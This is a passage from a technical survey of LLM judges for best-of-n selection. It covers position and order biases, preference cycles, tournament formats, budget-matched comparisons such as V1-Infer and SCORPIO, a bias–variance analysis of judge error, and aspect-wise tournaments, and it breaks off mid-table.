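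It matters more that the presentation order doesn't depend on the candidate. If the program always shows the lower-numbered candidate first, a correct response wins all four rounds with probability 0.9<sup>4</sup> = 0.66 if it is number 1, and 0.6<sup>4</sup> = 0.13 if it is number 16. The average over all numbers is still 0.32, so a fixed order does no harm on average if the numbering is random, but it does if, for example, the greedy response always comes first.

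### Order effects in pointwise scoring

A pointwise judge sees only one response, so there are no responses to swap, but many prompts list the possible scores with a description of each. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that this turns scoring into a multiple-choice question. They tested six open-weight judges on a five-point rubric, listing the scores in ten different orders. Each score appeared twice in each position, so a judge that ignored the order would choose each position 20 percent of the time.

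On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the first option 11.5 percent of the time and the last 31.4 percent. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often, at 27.8 percent, compared with 16.8 percent for the last. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

They then ranked four responses per prompt in two ways, by the average score over the ten orders and by the average of ten scores with the options in the usual order. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two rankings had different top responses on 21 percent of MT-Bench prompts, 36 percent of Vicuna-Bench prompts (both are sets of chat questions) and 38 percent of the news articles. Across all six judges, the figure ranged from 15 to 41 percent.

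These percentages may overstate the damage. The judges ran at temperature 0, so ten scores made with the same presentation order are nearly identical, and their average is close to a whole number. That leaves many ties among four responses, which averaging over ten orders can break. If two responses both score 4 in the usual order but average 4.1 and 3.8 over the ten orders, the pick may change even though no preference was reversed. This would help explain why GPT-OSS-120B, which had the weakest position bias, changed its pick about as often as the other judges.

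In the experiment, averaging scores over ten rubric orders improved the correlation with human ratings for most judges. Repeating the usual order ten times achieved only 8 percent of that gain, whereas three different orders achieved 70 percent and five achieved 87 percent. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. An operator who already scores each response several times should therefore shuffle the rubric between calls.

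Other remedies were weaker. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference, while adding worked examples of a low and a high score reduced the bias by about a third. A finer scale would help with ties but may increase position bias. With nine options instead of five, the bias was stronger in five of the six judges and roughly doubled in both Gemma models, though the nine-option results cover only two of the four datasets.

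When one prompt asks for several scores, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Moving a criterion to a different place in the list changed its average score by 0.2 to 0.5 points for most judges, and by 0.8 at most. This need not change the pick, because a shift that is equal for all candidates leaves their ranking the same. The top-pick figures above come from reordering the score options, not the criteria.

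### Biases that a swap doesn't reveal

If a judge favours long responses, the longer one wins in both orders and the pair counts as consistent. Running more comparisons doesn't remove this bias either. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on AlpacaEval to rank 20 models, and compared the result with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. When they compared every pair of models in a round-robin, instead of comparing each model with one fixed opponent, the rank correlation rose from 0.81 to 0.85. Also correcting for response length raised it to 0.96, even though the judge had already seen every pair in both orders. The experiment ranked models over many prompts, so the gain could be quite different when choosing among responses to a single prompt.

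Pairwise comparison may even give such a bias more influence than rating does, because tied ratings are broken at random. This is one possible reason Prometheus 2 7B had poor round-robin results on MBPP+.

The two formats can lead one judge to different preferences. Feng and colleagues checked how often a judge's separate scores agreed with its own comparisons. On the easy set, agreement ranged from 46 to 78 percent. On the hard set, no judge got above 42 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge when the response order was swapped, reached only 33 percent. Equal scores probably account for part of the disagreement, since a judge can still pick a winner when comparing two responses it scored equally. But SAGE has no reference labels in this test, so it doesn't show which format was right more often.

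### Counting preference cycles

The simplest violation of transitivity is a strict cycle, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ties allow milder violations, for example when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. A judge could sensibly produce that pattern if the differences between A and B and between B and C are each too small to notice, but their sum isn't. The measured rate of "non-transitivity" depends heavily on whether such cases count.

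Xu, Ruis and colleagues use two measures. The first, PNT, is the percentage of prompts on which the judge's preferences among three models' responses violate transitivity. For each pair of responses, they average the judge's probability of preferring the same response across both presentation orders, and count the pair as a tie if the average is between 0.475 and 0.525.

The second measure, soft non-transitivity deviation (SNTD), also registers violations that don't reverse a preference. Let φ<sub>AB</sub> be the probability that the judge prefers A to B. The Bradley–Terry model converts it into a quality gap, and the gaps from the other two pairs predict what it should have been:

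$$s_{AB} = \ln\frac{\phi_{AB}}{1-\phi_{AB}} \qquad \hat\phi_{AB} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{AC} - s_{BC})}}$$

(The published second formula lacks the minus sign, apparently by mistake.) SNTD averages the distance between φ and its prediction over the three pairs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If A beats B with probability 0.8 and B beats C with probability 0.8, A should beat C with probability 0.94. If the judge gives 0.6 instead, there is no cycle, but SNTD is higher.

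The table gives PNT for four triples of models, with A the strongest and C the weakest on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. The columns without ties drop the tie band, so nearly all the cases they count are strict cycles.

| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo, with ties | GPT-4 Turbo, without | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gaps large | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
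| Only B and C close | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| Only A and B close | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| Both gaps small | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo violated transitivity more often when the models were closer in quality, and its SNTD rose from 0.112 to 0.143. GPT-3.5 Turbo had about the same high rate however close the models were, with an SNTD of about 0.26. But strict cycles were rare for both judges. The highest rate in the table is 2.86 percent, or 23 of the 805 prompts, while a judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles on 25 percent of prompts.

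A judge can have a low rate of strict cycles and still be poor. One that always chose the longer response, for example, would never produce a cycle. GPT-3.5 Turbo had few strict cycles, yet swapping the order of the responses changed at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96 percent of prompts. Xu, Ruis and colleagues suspect that once averaging has removed the position bias, its remaining preferences come from other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses.

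#### Mostly order effects in another form

Cycles and order effects are closely linked in the same data. For the three models of similar quality, all of GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on 217 prompts stayed the same when the responses were swapped. Only one of these prompts had a violation of transitivity, compared with 67 (11 percent) of the other 588. Xu, Ruis and colleagues conclude that position bias isn't the only cause of non-transitivity, but here it or a close correlate was present in 67 of the 68 violations.

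SAGE's second measure leads to a similar conclusion. It is the smallest number of verdicts that must change to make a judge's preferences on a question into a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. Each question has 30 verdicts, two for each of the 15 pairs. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 4.08 changes on average and Llama 3.1 8B needed 8.87. Any pair whose two verdicts contradict each other needs at least one change. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, these are a quarter of the 15 pairs, which accounts for 3.75 changes, so all other contradictions add only 0.33 changes per question. Across the thirteen judges, this remainder ranges from 0.16 to 0.86.

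That doesn't prove the rest of the preferences are transitive. When the two verdicts on a pair disagree, the ranking can use whichever fits, which hides any cycle that runs through the pair. The small remainder is therefore better evidence of transitivity for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave consistent verdicts on three quarters of the pairs, than for Llama 3.1 8B, which did so on fewer than half.

Reducing one kind of inconsistency can increase the other. When GPT-4 Turbo reasoned step by step before comparing responses from the three similar models, about 71 percent of its verdicts stayed the same after the responses were swapped, compared with 60 percent without reasoning. But the number of prompts with transitivity violations rose from 68 to 153. Xu, Ruis and colleagues think reasoning leads the judge to apply different criteria to different pairs. Part of the rise may also come from averaging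 the verdicts from the two orders. After reasoning, a judge tends to be nearly certain, so two contradictory verdicts average to almost exactly 0.5 and count as a tie. Without reasoning, a judge might give the same response probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, which average to 0.6 and count as a win.

If the judge's criteria shift from pair to pair, keeping them fixed should help. Feng and colleagues had the judge write a rubric once per question and use it for every pair. This reduced the share of changed verdicts by 16 percent and the number of necessary corrections by 11 percent, both in relative terms.

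#### A much higher figure

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report non-transitivity of 68 percent for Qwen2.5-Max, also on AlpacaEval, but they measure it differently. For each prompt, they draw an arrow from the loser to the winner of every comparison, or arrows both ways if swapping the order of the two responses changes the verdict. The 68 percent is the share of all responses that belong to a group of three or more in which one can follow arrows from any response to any other. Groups in which every pair is tied don't count.

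A single tie can make a large group of responses count as non-transitive. Suppose a judge ranks four responses A, B, C, D in that order and is consistent on every pair except A and D, which counts as a tie because swapping the presentation order changes the verdict. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D ties with A, so all four responses count as non-transitive. Two of the four possible triples violate transitivity under the PNT rules, although there are no strict cycles. A round-robin still picks A, with 2.5 points against 2 for B.

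Yu and colleagues also trained judges without the preferences that caused these groups, which meant removing about a fifth of the training data. The judges became more consistent, with non-transitivity falling from 64 to 51 percent, but their agreement with human choices rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

### How a cycle changes the pick

Suppose a judge prefers response A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to a fourth response, D. In a round-robin, A, B and C each win two matches and D wins none. The matches among A, B and C don't break the tie, because each of them wins one and loses one.

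A knockout always produces a single winner, but the draw decides which one.

| First round | Winners | Final |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | A and C | C wins |
| A–C and B–D | C and B | B wins |
| A–D and B–C | A and B | A wins |

The leader that meets D in the first round wins the tournament, because the other two leaders play each other and the winner of that match then loses to D's opponent. Repeating the votes doesn't help, since the judge already gives the same verdict each time. In a sequential scan, the winner is whichever of the three leaders comes last in the list. In a tournament with a single pivot, the winner is the response that beats the pivot, but if D is the pivot, the three leaders tie again.

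So none of these formats can recover a best response that the judge's verdicts don't identify. This is why tournament guarantees that rely on an underlying ranking have to exclude cycles. A round-robin at least shows the tie, while a knockout returns a winner with no sign of a problem. If the draw and the tie-break are random, every format gives each of the three leaders the same chance of being picked, though the one with D as the pivot does so only after its tie-break. The expected quality of the pick is then the average of the three. If their qualities are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, that average is 0.02 below the best. If two are correct solutions and one is wrong, the pick is wrong on average in a third of the problems where such a cycle occurs.

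Probabilities can break the tie. Suppose the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with 0.6 and C to A with 0.55. A's probabilities against the other two leaders add up to 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35, compared with 0.95 for C and 0.7 for B. The method of Kwok and colleagues adds up probabilities in this way, so it would favour A, whose one loss was narrow.

A pool of 16 responses has 560 triples, so it would contain about 16 strict cycles at GPT-4 Turbo's highest rate of 2.86 percent. Most would involve middling responses, and cycles among those rarely affect who wins a round-robin. In a knockout, they can affect the winner indirectly by changing which opponents the best response meets.

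Rankings based on comparisons with a fixed opponent can also depend on which opponent is used. Xu, Ruis and colleagues used each of their 20 models in turn as the common opponent for the others, and only a fifth of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. Many of the changes may have been small, but they suggest that a pivot tournament should average over several pivots.

### Close pairs and the choice of one winner

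Brocai and Becker argue that these measures are weak evidence of a judge's ability to rank, because most inconsistencies occur between items of similar strength, where they do the least harm. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an item that is stronger by 0.2 wins 55 percent of its comparisons, and one that is stronger by 3 wins 95 percent. A well-calibrated judge with some noise can be expected to change its verdict on the first pair at times, but a changed verdict on the second is a real error.

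They illustrate this with simulated judges that all agree with the human choice on 60 percent of pairs and differ only in which pairs they get wrong. The judges that made more of their errors on pairs far apart in quality produced a much worse ranking.

The tests with real judges used 200 texts for the reading task and 200 student essays. The reading texts already had a ranking based on teachers' comparisons, and human raters had graded the essays from 1 to 6. The table shows the results on the reading task. Close pairs are the quarter of pairs that differ least in the teachers' ranking, and distant pairs are the quarter that differ most.

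| Judge | Same verdict after swap, close pairs | Same verdict after swap, distant pairs | Non-transitive triples | Rank correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 72% | 90% | 10.7% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 96% | 9.9% | 0.83 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 70% | 92% | 6.6% | 0.76 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 73% | 97% | 4.9% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% | 27.2% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% | 7.8% | 0.83 |

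No judge produced a strict cycle on either task. Nearly all the non-transitive triples were mild, with two ties and one clear preference. Across the judges and tasks, their frequency correlated at 0.93 with the share of verdicts that changed when the order of the responses was swapped, so the two tests measured nearly the same thing.

Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict on 78 percent of all pairs when the order of the two texts was swapped, compared with 22 percent for GPT-5.4 nano, yet the two models ranked the texts about equally well. Each text takes part in many comparisons, and the few clear verdicts were enough to put it roughly in the right place. This works only if each text appears in both positions about equally often, because otherwise the position preference doesn't average out.

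#### Is consistency a useful guide to accuracy?

Over the twelve combinations of judge and task, the rank correlation between consistency and ranking accuracy was 0.56 for all pairs, 0.25 for close pairs and 0.90 for distant pairs. Only the last was statistically significant. Brocai and Becker conclude that overall consistency is too noisy to use for choosing a judge. But 0.56 isn't a weak correlation, and even a fairly strong one can miss significance with twelve data points from only six judges. The contrast between close and distant pairs supports their argument better than the lack of significance.

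SAGE seems to show the opposite. Feng and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89 when they compared their consistency measures with the thirteen judges' error rates on questions with reference labels. The two results may be compatible. The judges in SAGE range from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a weak model is likely to be both inconsistent and inaccurate. Feng and colleagues also counted errors on individual judgments, which don't average out as they do in a ranking of 200 texts. One of their two label sets, the adversarial part of LLMBar, contains pairs with a clearly better response, so the errors there are on pairs far apart in quality.

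Consistency may therefore help to weed out poor judges from a broad field, without being precise enough to choose between two decent ones.

#### From ranking to selection

Only the top-ranked response matters in best-of-n selection. If the judge makes mistakes only on close pairs, the loss in quality is limited, and the limit depends on the format. Suppose a judge always picks the better response when two differ by more than 0.05 in quality, but may pick either one otherwise, even if its choices form cycles. In a knockout with 16 candidates, the best response can lose to one that is 0.05 worse, which can lose in the next round to one that is another 0.05 worse, and so on. After four rounds, the winner can be at most 0.20 worse than the best response.

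The winner of a round-robin can be at most 0.10 worse than the best response. A response that is more than 0.10 worse than the best can beat only responses that are at most 0.05 better than itself. The best response beats all of those, because it is more than 0.05 above them, and it also beats the weaker response. It therefore has at least one more win, so the weaker response can't come first. These are worst cases, and the usual loss would be much smaller in both formats.

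This picture fits correct and incorrect solutions less well. Their labels always put them far apart, even if they differ by a single sign and look almost the same to the judge. Brocai and Becker note that close pairs become rare when there is an objective standard and the candidates are well separated. But the judge sees only the text, and in the experiments with *Reward Reasoning Model* the 7B judge was right on just 58 percent of mixed GPQA pairs. A verdict that changes when the order is swapped does no harm if both solutions are correct, but it can lead to a wrong final answer if only one is. An overall swap rate counts both kinds of change, so an operator with some labelled problems would learn more by measuring it on mixed pairs alone.

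The human rankings that Brocai and Becker used don't show how much this matters for reranking. Their texts come from many writers and vary widely in quality, whereas a candidate pool comes from one model, and SAGE's hard set shows how much less consistent judges are on such pools. Readability and essay quality are also partly matters of taste, and many essays share the same grade from 1 to 6, so some of the close pairs may be ties. The accuracy measure is also limited because it covers the order of all 200 texts. Gemma 3 4B ranked them about as well as GPT-5.4 nano, but it could seldom choose between close ones. A best-of-n selector has to make that choice whenever several good responses reach the top.

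## Experiments that give scores and tournaments the same budget

A tournament usually uses more judge calls than a single round of scoring, so part of its gain may come from the extra calls. Three experiments from 2026 aim to control for this by giving both methods the same budget. They measure the budget in different units, and the unit affects how well pointwise scoring does.

### V1-Infer, a Swiss tournament with a fixed number of calls

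Singh and colleagues call their Swiss tournament V1-Infer. As described earlier, each match has a weight w that grows with the gap between the judge's two ratings, and a solution's score is its weighted win rate:

$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

The sums run over the opponents so far, and v is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A solution that wins one match by 9 to 3 and loses another by 5 to 6 scores 0.67/(0.67 + 0.11) = 0.86, although it won only half its matches. Singh and colleagues set the minimum weight at 0.1, which only affects exact ties because a one-point gap already gives a weight of 0.11.

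With 16 solutions, the first phase, coverage, takes two rounds because every solution must meet at least two opponents. In the second round, winners mostly meet winners. In the Swiss phase, the program pairs each solution with whichever of the next eight in the ranking has the closest score. It favors a new opponent only when several are equally close.

The budget is one, two or three comparisons per solution, which for 16 solutions means two, four or six rounds. At the lowest budget, the coverage phase uses every comparison. At the middle budget, if there are no ties, V1-Infer works like a knockout tournament. Unbeaten solutions keep meeting each other, and after four rounds only one is left, with a score of exactly 1. Fifteen comparisons decide the winner, and the other 17 can't change the pick because they are between solutions that have already lost. A beaten solution can overtake the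 leader only at the highest budget.

#### The gains over single scores

Singh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and two 4B versions of Qwen3 each judge their own solutions. The programming problems came from CodeContests (165 problems) and two editions of LiveCodeBench, v5 (279) and v6 (131). The mathematics problems came from the school competitions AIME and HMMT. The pointwise baseline scored each solution once, on the same ten-point scale. The table shows how many percentage points V1-Infer gained over this baseline with 16 solutions per problem.

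| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| CodeContests | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| HMMT | 10.0 | 6.7 |

The HMMT set has only 30 problems, so the largest gain is three problems. In these comparisons, both methods judged the same number of solutions, but pointwise scoring used 16 judge calls per problem, while V1-Infer could use up to 48.

A second comparison gave both methods 64 calls in total, including the calls used to generate solutions. Pointwise scoring used 32 calls for solutions and 32 for scores, while V1-Infer used 16 for solutions and 48 for comparisons. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, pointwise scoring averaged about 33 percent on the programming benchmarks and V1-Infer 45 percent.

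The number of calls alone therefore doesn't explain the gain. But the pointwise method used its extra calls on more solutions and still scored each one only once. Scoring 16 solutions three times each, again with 64 calls, would have reduced random error and broken some ties. Ties were a serious problem here, and a larger pool doesn't help when the judge gives most solutions the top score. On one LiveCodeBench problem, the pointwise judge gave 12 of 16 solutions a 10, though only four were correct.

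#### Patches for real software

Singh and colleagues also tested V1-Infer on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues from open-source Python projects. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each issue. The same model then judged the patches from only the issue description and the code changes. The patches that V1-Infer picked resolved 33.3 percent of the issues, compared with 28.3 percent for pointwise scoring and 26.3 percent for taking the first patch. The lead over pointwise scoring is 15 issues, and the paper gives no error bars.

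Ties seem to have decided many of the pointwise picks. In all five published examples, the pointwise ranking starts with a run of patches in their original order, as it would if the program broke ties by taking the earliest patch. In three of them, the pick was the first patch in the original order.

In one example, pointwise scoring picked a small change to the web framework Django that fixed the issue, while V1-Infer picked a longer patch that changed two files and introduced new errors. Singh and colleagues suggest that a complex patch can look more thorough when the judge compares it with a simple one. If the judge favors complex patches in every match, they will have an advantage throughout the tournament.

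#### Training the judge for its format

Some JETTS judges were trained in only one format, which made the formats hard to compare. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by training two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with the same recipe. They trained both to write programs, and also trained one to rate pairs of solutions and the other to score single solutions. The pairwise version outperformed the other by 6.5 points on LiveCodeBench v5, 6.8 on v6 and 7.3 on CodeContests.

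However, each version judged its own solutions, and the pairwise version also wrote better ones. On CodeContests, its solutions were about six points more accurate before any selection, which could account for most of the 7.3-point lead.

### How much scoring the same budget would buy

Counting calls leaves out the cost of reading a second response in each comparison. The next table shows how many scores per response V1-Infer's highest budget, 48 comparisons for 16 responses, would buy, assuming a 200-token question and 1,000-token responses. The prices are 3 cents per million tokens read and 10 cents per million written.

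| What the judge writes | Equal calls | Equal tokens | Equal dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens per call | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 5,000 tokens per call | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 5,000 tokens per response it reads | 3.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

If the judge reasons at the same length whether it scores one response or compares two, the number of calls is a fairly good measure of the budget. But if it checks each of two programs as carefully as it would check one alone, it may write twice as much in a comparison. Three comparisons per response would then use about as much compute as six scores per response.

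The size of a lead can also depend on whether the budget is measured in calls or tokens. In Landesberg's round-robin with GPT-5, scoring gained 1.7 times as much as comparison per call, but 2.4 times as much per token.

It is hard to say which method the call count favoured in the 64-call experiment. The pointwise method generated 16 more solutions than V1-Infer, and generating a long solution can take much more compute than judging it. Even if a comparison takes twice as much compute as a score, V1-Infer used less compute overall if generating a solution takes more than four times as much as a score.

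*BOSS* (2026), a study of how to divide tokens between writing and judging, uses a stricter rule. Every method has the same token limit per problem, and the full prompt for a comparison, including both responses, counts toward that limit every time the judge repeats the comparison. The judge may write only four tokens, so almost all the tokens used for judging are ones it reads. Methods with equal limits may still use different numbers of tokens, because the program makes a call only if enough tokens remain for the most that call could use. *BOSS* therefore also reports how many tokens each method actually used.

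### SCORPIO, random groups on a budget in dollars

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measure the budget in dollars. They add up the price of every token the model reads or writes, including those used to write the solutions. Their pools have 128 solutions per problem, and the model again judges its own work.

Their method, SCORPIO, rates solutions in groups instead of running a tournament. In each round, the program shuffles the 128 solutions and splits them into 32 groups of four. The judge reads each group in one call and rates all four from 1 to 10. After several rounds, the solution with the highest average rating wins. A round takes 32 calls, compared with 128 for a round of pointwise scoring, although each call is longer.

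Buvanesh and colleagues compared SCORPIO with V1-Infer and with pointwise scoring, in which the judge scored each solution repeatedly and the program averaged the scores. The earlier experiment lacked this baseline. Each method's judging budget was at most that of three rounds of pointwise scoring. The researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B on problems from HMMT, LiveCodeBench v6 and Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

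On HMMT and the puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than that of the better of the other two methods, and matching that method's best accuracy cost SCORPIO 17 to 41 percent less. On LiveCodeBench v6, all three methods reached about the same accuracy. Singh and colleagues had found that comparison clearly beat single scores on programming problems, but here it had little or no advantage over repeated scores. The larger pools may also have contributed to the difference.

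#### Why a second answer helps

One HMMT problem shows what a judge can learn from seeing solutions together. It asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. The correct answer is 1/576, but a solver who assumes all three numbers are greater than 1 gets 576. Of the 128 solutions, 45 had the correct answer and 67 had 576, so majority voting picks the wrong answer.

Buvanesh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B rate one of the wrong solutions 20 times on its own and 20 times in random groups of four. The solution got a 10 in 19 of the 20 individual ratings, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 of the 20 group ratings. In one of these groups, another solution had the answer 1/576, and the judge identified that nothing in the problem required numbers greater than 1.

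This works best when the group contains a different answer. For this problem, when the wrong solution is paired at random, its partner is correct 35 percent of the time, while a group of four includes at least one correct solution 73 percent of the time. But larger groups don't always help. With groups of eight, systematic errors increased on LiveCodeBench, possibly because the judge had too many programs to compare at once.

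### Splitting the judge's error into bias and variance

Even the best results, from SCORPIO, levelled off an average of 14.3 points below the limit, Pass@128, across the six combinations of model and benchmark. To find out why more judging didn't close the gap, Buvanesh and colleagues split the judge's error into two parts.

Take one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. Let Z be 1 if the judge's final scores fail to put the correct one first, and 0 if they succeed. Let p be the probability that Z is 1. Since Z is always 0 or 1, Z<sup>2</sup> equals Z, and the average of Z<sup>2</sup> is also p. The variance of Z is the average of Z<sup>2</sup> minus the square of the average of Z, which gives

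$$\text{Var}(Z) = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

and therefore

$$p = \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

The ranking error is the average of p over all mixed pairs, so it splits in the same way. With one vote, the three judges from the earlier calculation on repeated errors all rank 20 percent of mixed pairs wrongly.

| Judge | Squared bias | Variance | Error with very many votes |
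|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 20% of the time on every pair | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0% |
| Always wrong on a fifth of pairs | 0.20 | 0 | 20% |
| Wrong 5% of the time on most pairs, 65% on a quarter | 0.11 | 0.09 | 25% |

The first judge has some squared bias even though more votes would remove all its errors, so squared bias at a small budget is not the same as permanent error. With more votes, squared bias can fall at first because averaging corrects pairs the judge usually gets right, then level off because averaging makes the other errors more consistent.

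Buvanesh and colleagues estimated p from 20 independent repetitions of each method. The square of such an estimate is too high on average, so they subtracted a correction for sampling noise.

With more judging, variance fell in nearly all cases, while squared bias fell a little and then levelled off. For SCORPIO, doubling the rounds from 10 to 20 reduced variance by 19 to 28 percent but changed squared bias by at most 8 percent. Variance was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

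#### How to read the 91 to 99 percent

After 20 rounds, squared bias made up 66 to 87 percent of the ranking error. Buvanesh and colleagues extrapolate the variance curve to unlimited rounds and estimate that this share would rise to 91 to 99 percent.

With enough independent rounds, the order of almost any pair becomes fixed, correctly or not, so p approaches 0 or 1 and the variance disappears. Nearly all the remaining error is then bias, even for an excellent judge, so the amount of bias is a better measure of the judge than its share of the error. For Qwen3.5-4B on LiveCodeBench v6, the squared bias after 20 rounds was 0.18 and the total ranking error was 0.23.

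Ties complicate the comparison between formats because Z counts equal scores as an error. If a judge gives both solutions a 10 every time, p is 1 and all of the error counts as bias, although breaking the tie at random would pick the right solution half the time. Pointwise scoring had more bias than SCORPIO, and ties may explain some of the difference.

#### Changing the judge

More rounds can't remove bias, but a different judge can. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3.5-4B's solutions with SCORPIO, the ranking error on LiveCodeBench v6 fell from 0.23 to 0.13. The accuracy of the pick rose from 57.0 to 71.6 percent. On HMMT, it rose from 67.6 to 75.0 percent. Changing the format had made little difference to the best accuracy on LiveCodeBench v6, so there the judge mattered far more. (At the prices in the paper, GPT-OSS-20B was also cheaper per token.)

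Two judges of similar quality may make different mistakes. Gemma-4-E4B had about as much bias as Qwen3.5-4B on LiveCodeBench v6, but the two disagreed on 13.9 percent of mixed pairs. Combining their ratings might therefore remove some errors that repeated ratings from either judge alone could not, though Buvanesh and colleagues did not test this.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, had the same problem. When it chose among eight of its own attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, its accuracy levelled off about nine points below Pass@8.

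### Random pairs against Swiss pairs

SCORPIO differs from V1-Infer in group size as well as pairing. Buvanesh and colleagues ran SCORPIO with groups of two so that each judge call contained two solutions in both methods. Variance fell faster with random pairs on both HMMT and LiveCodeBench v6. Bias was lower with random pairs on HMMT and with Swiss pairs on LiveCodeBench. At larger budgets, random pairing had a similar or lower total error than Swiss pairing.

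Singh and colleagues had found the opposite. With the same model on LiveCodeBench v6, V1-Infer was right on 76.3 percent of problems and random pairing on 72.5 percent. That difference is five of 131 problems, so it could easily be due to chance.

The size of the pool may also matter. V1-Infer needs four rounds to leave a single unbeaten solution out of 16, and its largest budget allows six. With 128 solutions, it needs seven. If a comparison takes at least as much compute as a score, the compute for three rounds of pointwise scoring is enough for at most 384 comparisons, or six rounds. If there are no ties, at least two solutions are then still unbeaten, each with a score of exactly 1. If a comparison takes 1.5 times as much compute as a score, the budget allows four rounds and leaves eight unbeaten solutions. V1-Infer can't separate the unbeaten solutions, however large their winning margins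 were.

The test with groups of two may not fully isolate the effect of pairing because, according to the published algorithm, SCORPIO averages the ratings while V1-Infer converts them to a weighted win rate. Win rates are also harder to compare after Swiss pairing, because strong solutions have been paired with stronger opponents and the formula doesn't correct for this. Buvanesh and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the higher variance, which is that solutions with similar scores are harder to tell apart.

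### Comparing one aspect at a time

An operator can also spend extra calls on different questions about the same pair. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, run a knockout among eight candidates in which five verifiers vote on each match. All five are the same LLM with different prompts, such as one about logical soundness and another about calculation errors. Each verifier sees the pair in both orders and may express no preference. If its two verdicts conflict, the program assigns its vote at random.

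The candidates came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B, and smaller Gemini and GPT models judged them. The tasks were AIME (150 problems), HMMT (93), multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (300) and two chess tasks with 300 problems each. In Chess Validity, the model must complete the last move of a game with a legal square. In Chess Optimality, it suggests a move, and the chess program Stockfish rates the resulting position.

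Two controls separate the effect of comparison from the effect of splitting the judgment into aspects. In the first, each verifier approves or rejects candidates one at a time on its own aspect, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. The second keeps the knockout but asks the judge only which solution is better overall, once or five times per match. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, for GPT-5.2's candidates.

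| Task | Approval by aspect | General comparison, one vote | General comparison, five votes | Comparison by aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 78.0 | 66.7 | 69.3 | 82.7 |
| HMMT | 36.6 | 28.0 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.7 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| Chess Validity | 62.0 | 59.3 | 61.7 | 70.0 |

The four methods ranked in the same order on all of these tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro's candidates. Comparison by aspect was always best, but approval by aspect beat the general comparison even with five votes. So comparing solutions side by side was not enough for good selection.

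The small gain from extra votes fits the analysis of bias. Asking the same question five times reduces only random error, and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points across the two generators. Asking five different questions can also reduce systematic error, provided that the verifiers don't all share it. However, every aspect prompt includes an instruction to think out loud. If the general question had no such instruction, part of the gap comes from reasoning.

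With GPT-5.2's candidates, comparison scored 2.3 to 8.0 points higher than approval when both used aspects. When both used comparison and five votes, aspects scored 4.0 to 13.3 points higher than the general question. Guan and Du did not test a general approval question, so these results don't show how much comparison would help without aspects.

Approval also has a coarse scale. Five yes-or-no votes give only six possible totals, so at least two of eight candidates must tie. Finer scores for each aspect might have narrowed the gap.

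For seven of the ten combinations of these two generators with the five tasks, including Chess Optimality, the 95 percent interval for the difference from approval excludes zero. These intervals don't account for variation in how the brackets are drawn. When Guan and Du drew the brackets for GPT-5.2's HMMT candidates five times, the average was 38.1 percent instead of 39.8, which cuts the lead over approval from 3.2 points to 1.5.

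### Knockout, double elimination and Swiss on chess

Guan and Du used the chess tasks to compare tournament formats with the same verifiers. In double elimination, a candidate drops out after its second loss. The Swiss tournament had three rounds. Validity is the percentage of legal squares, and optimality is the average Stockfish rating in pawns.

| Format | Matches | Validity, GPT-5.2 | Validity, Gemini | Optimality, GPT-5.2 | Optimality, Gemini |
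|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by aspect | – | 62.0 | 97.3 | 1.856 | 0.056 |
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0 | 98.7 | 1.982 | 0.166 |
| Double elimination | 14–15 | 72.3 | 99.0 | 1.905 | 0.194 |
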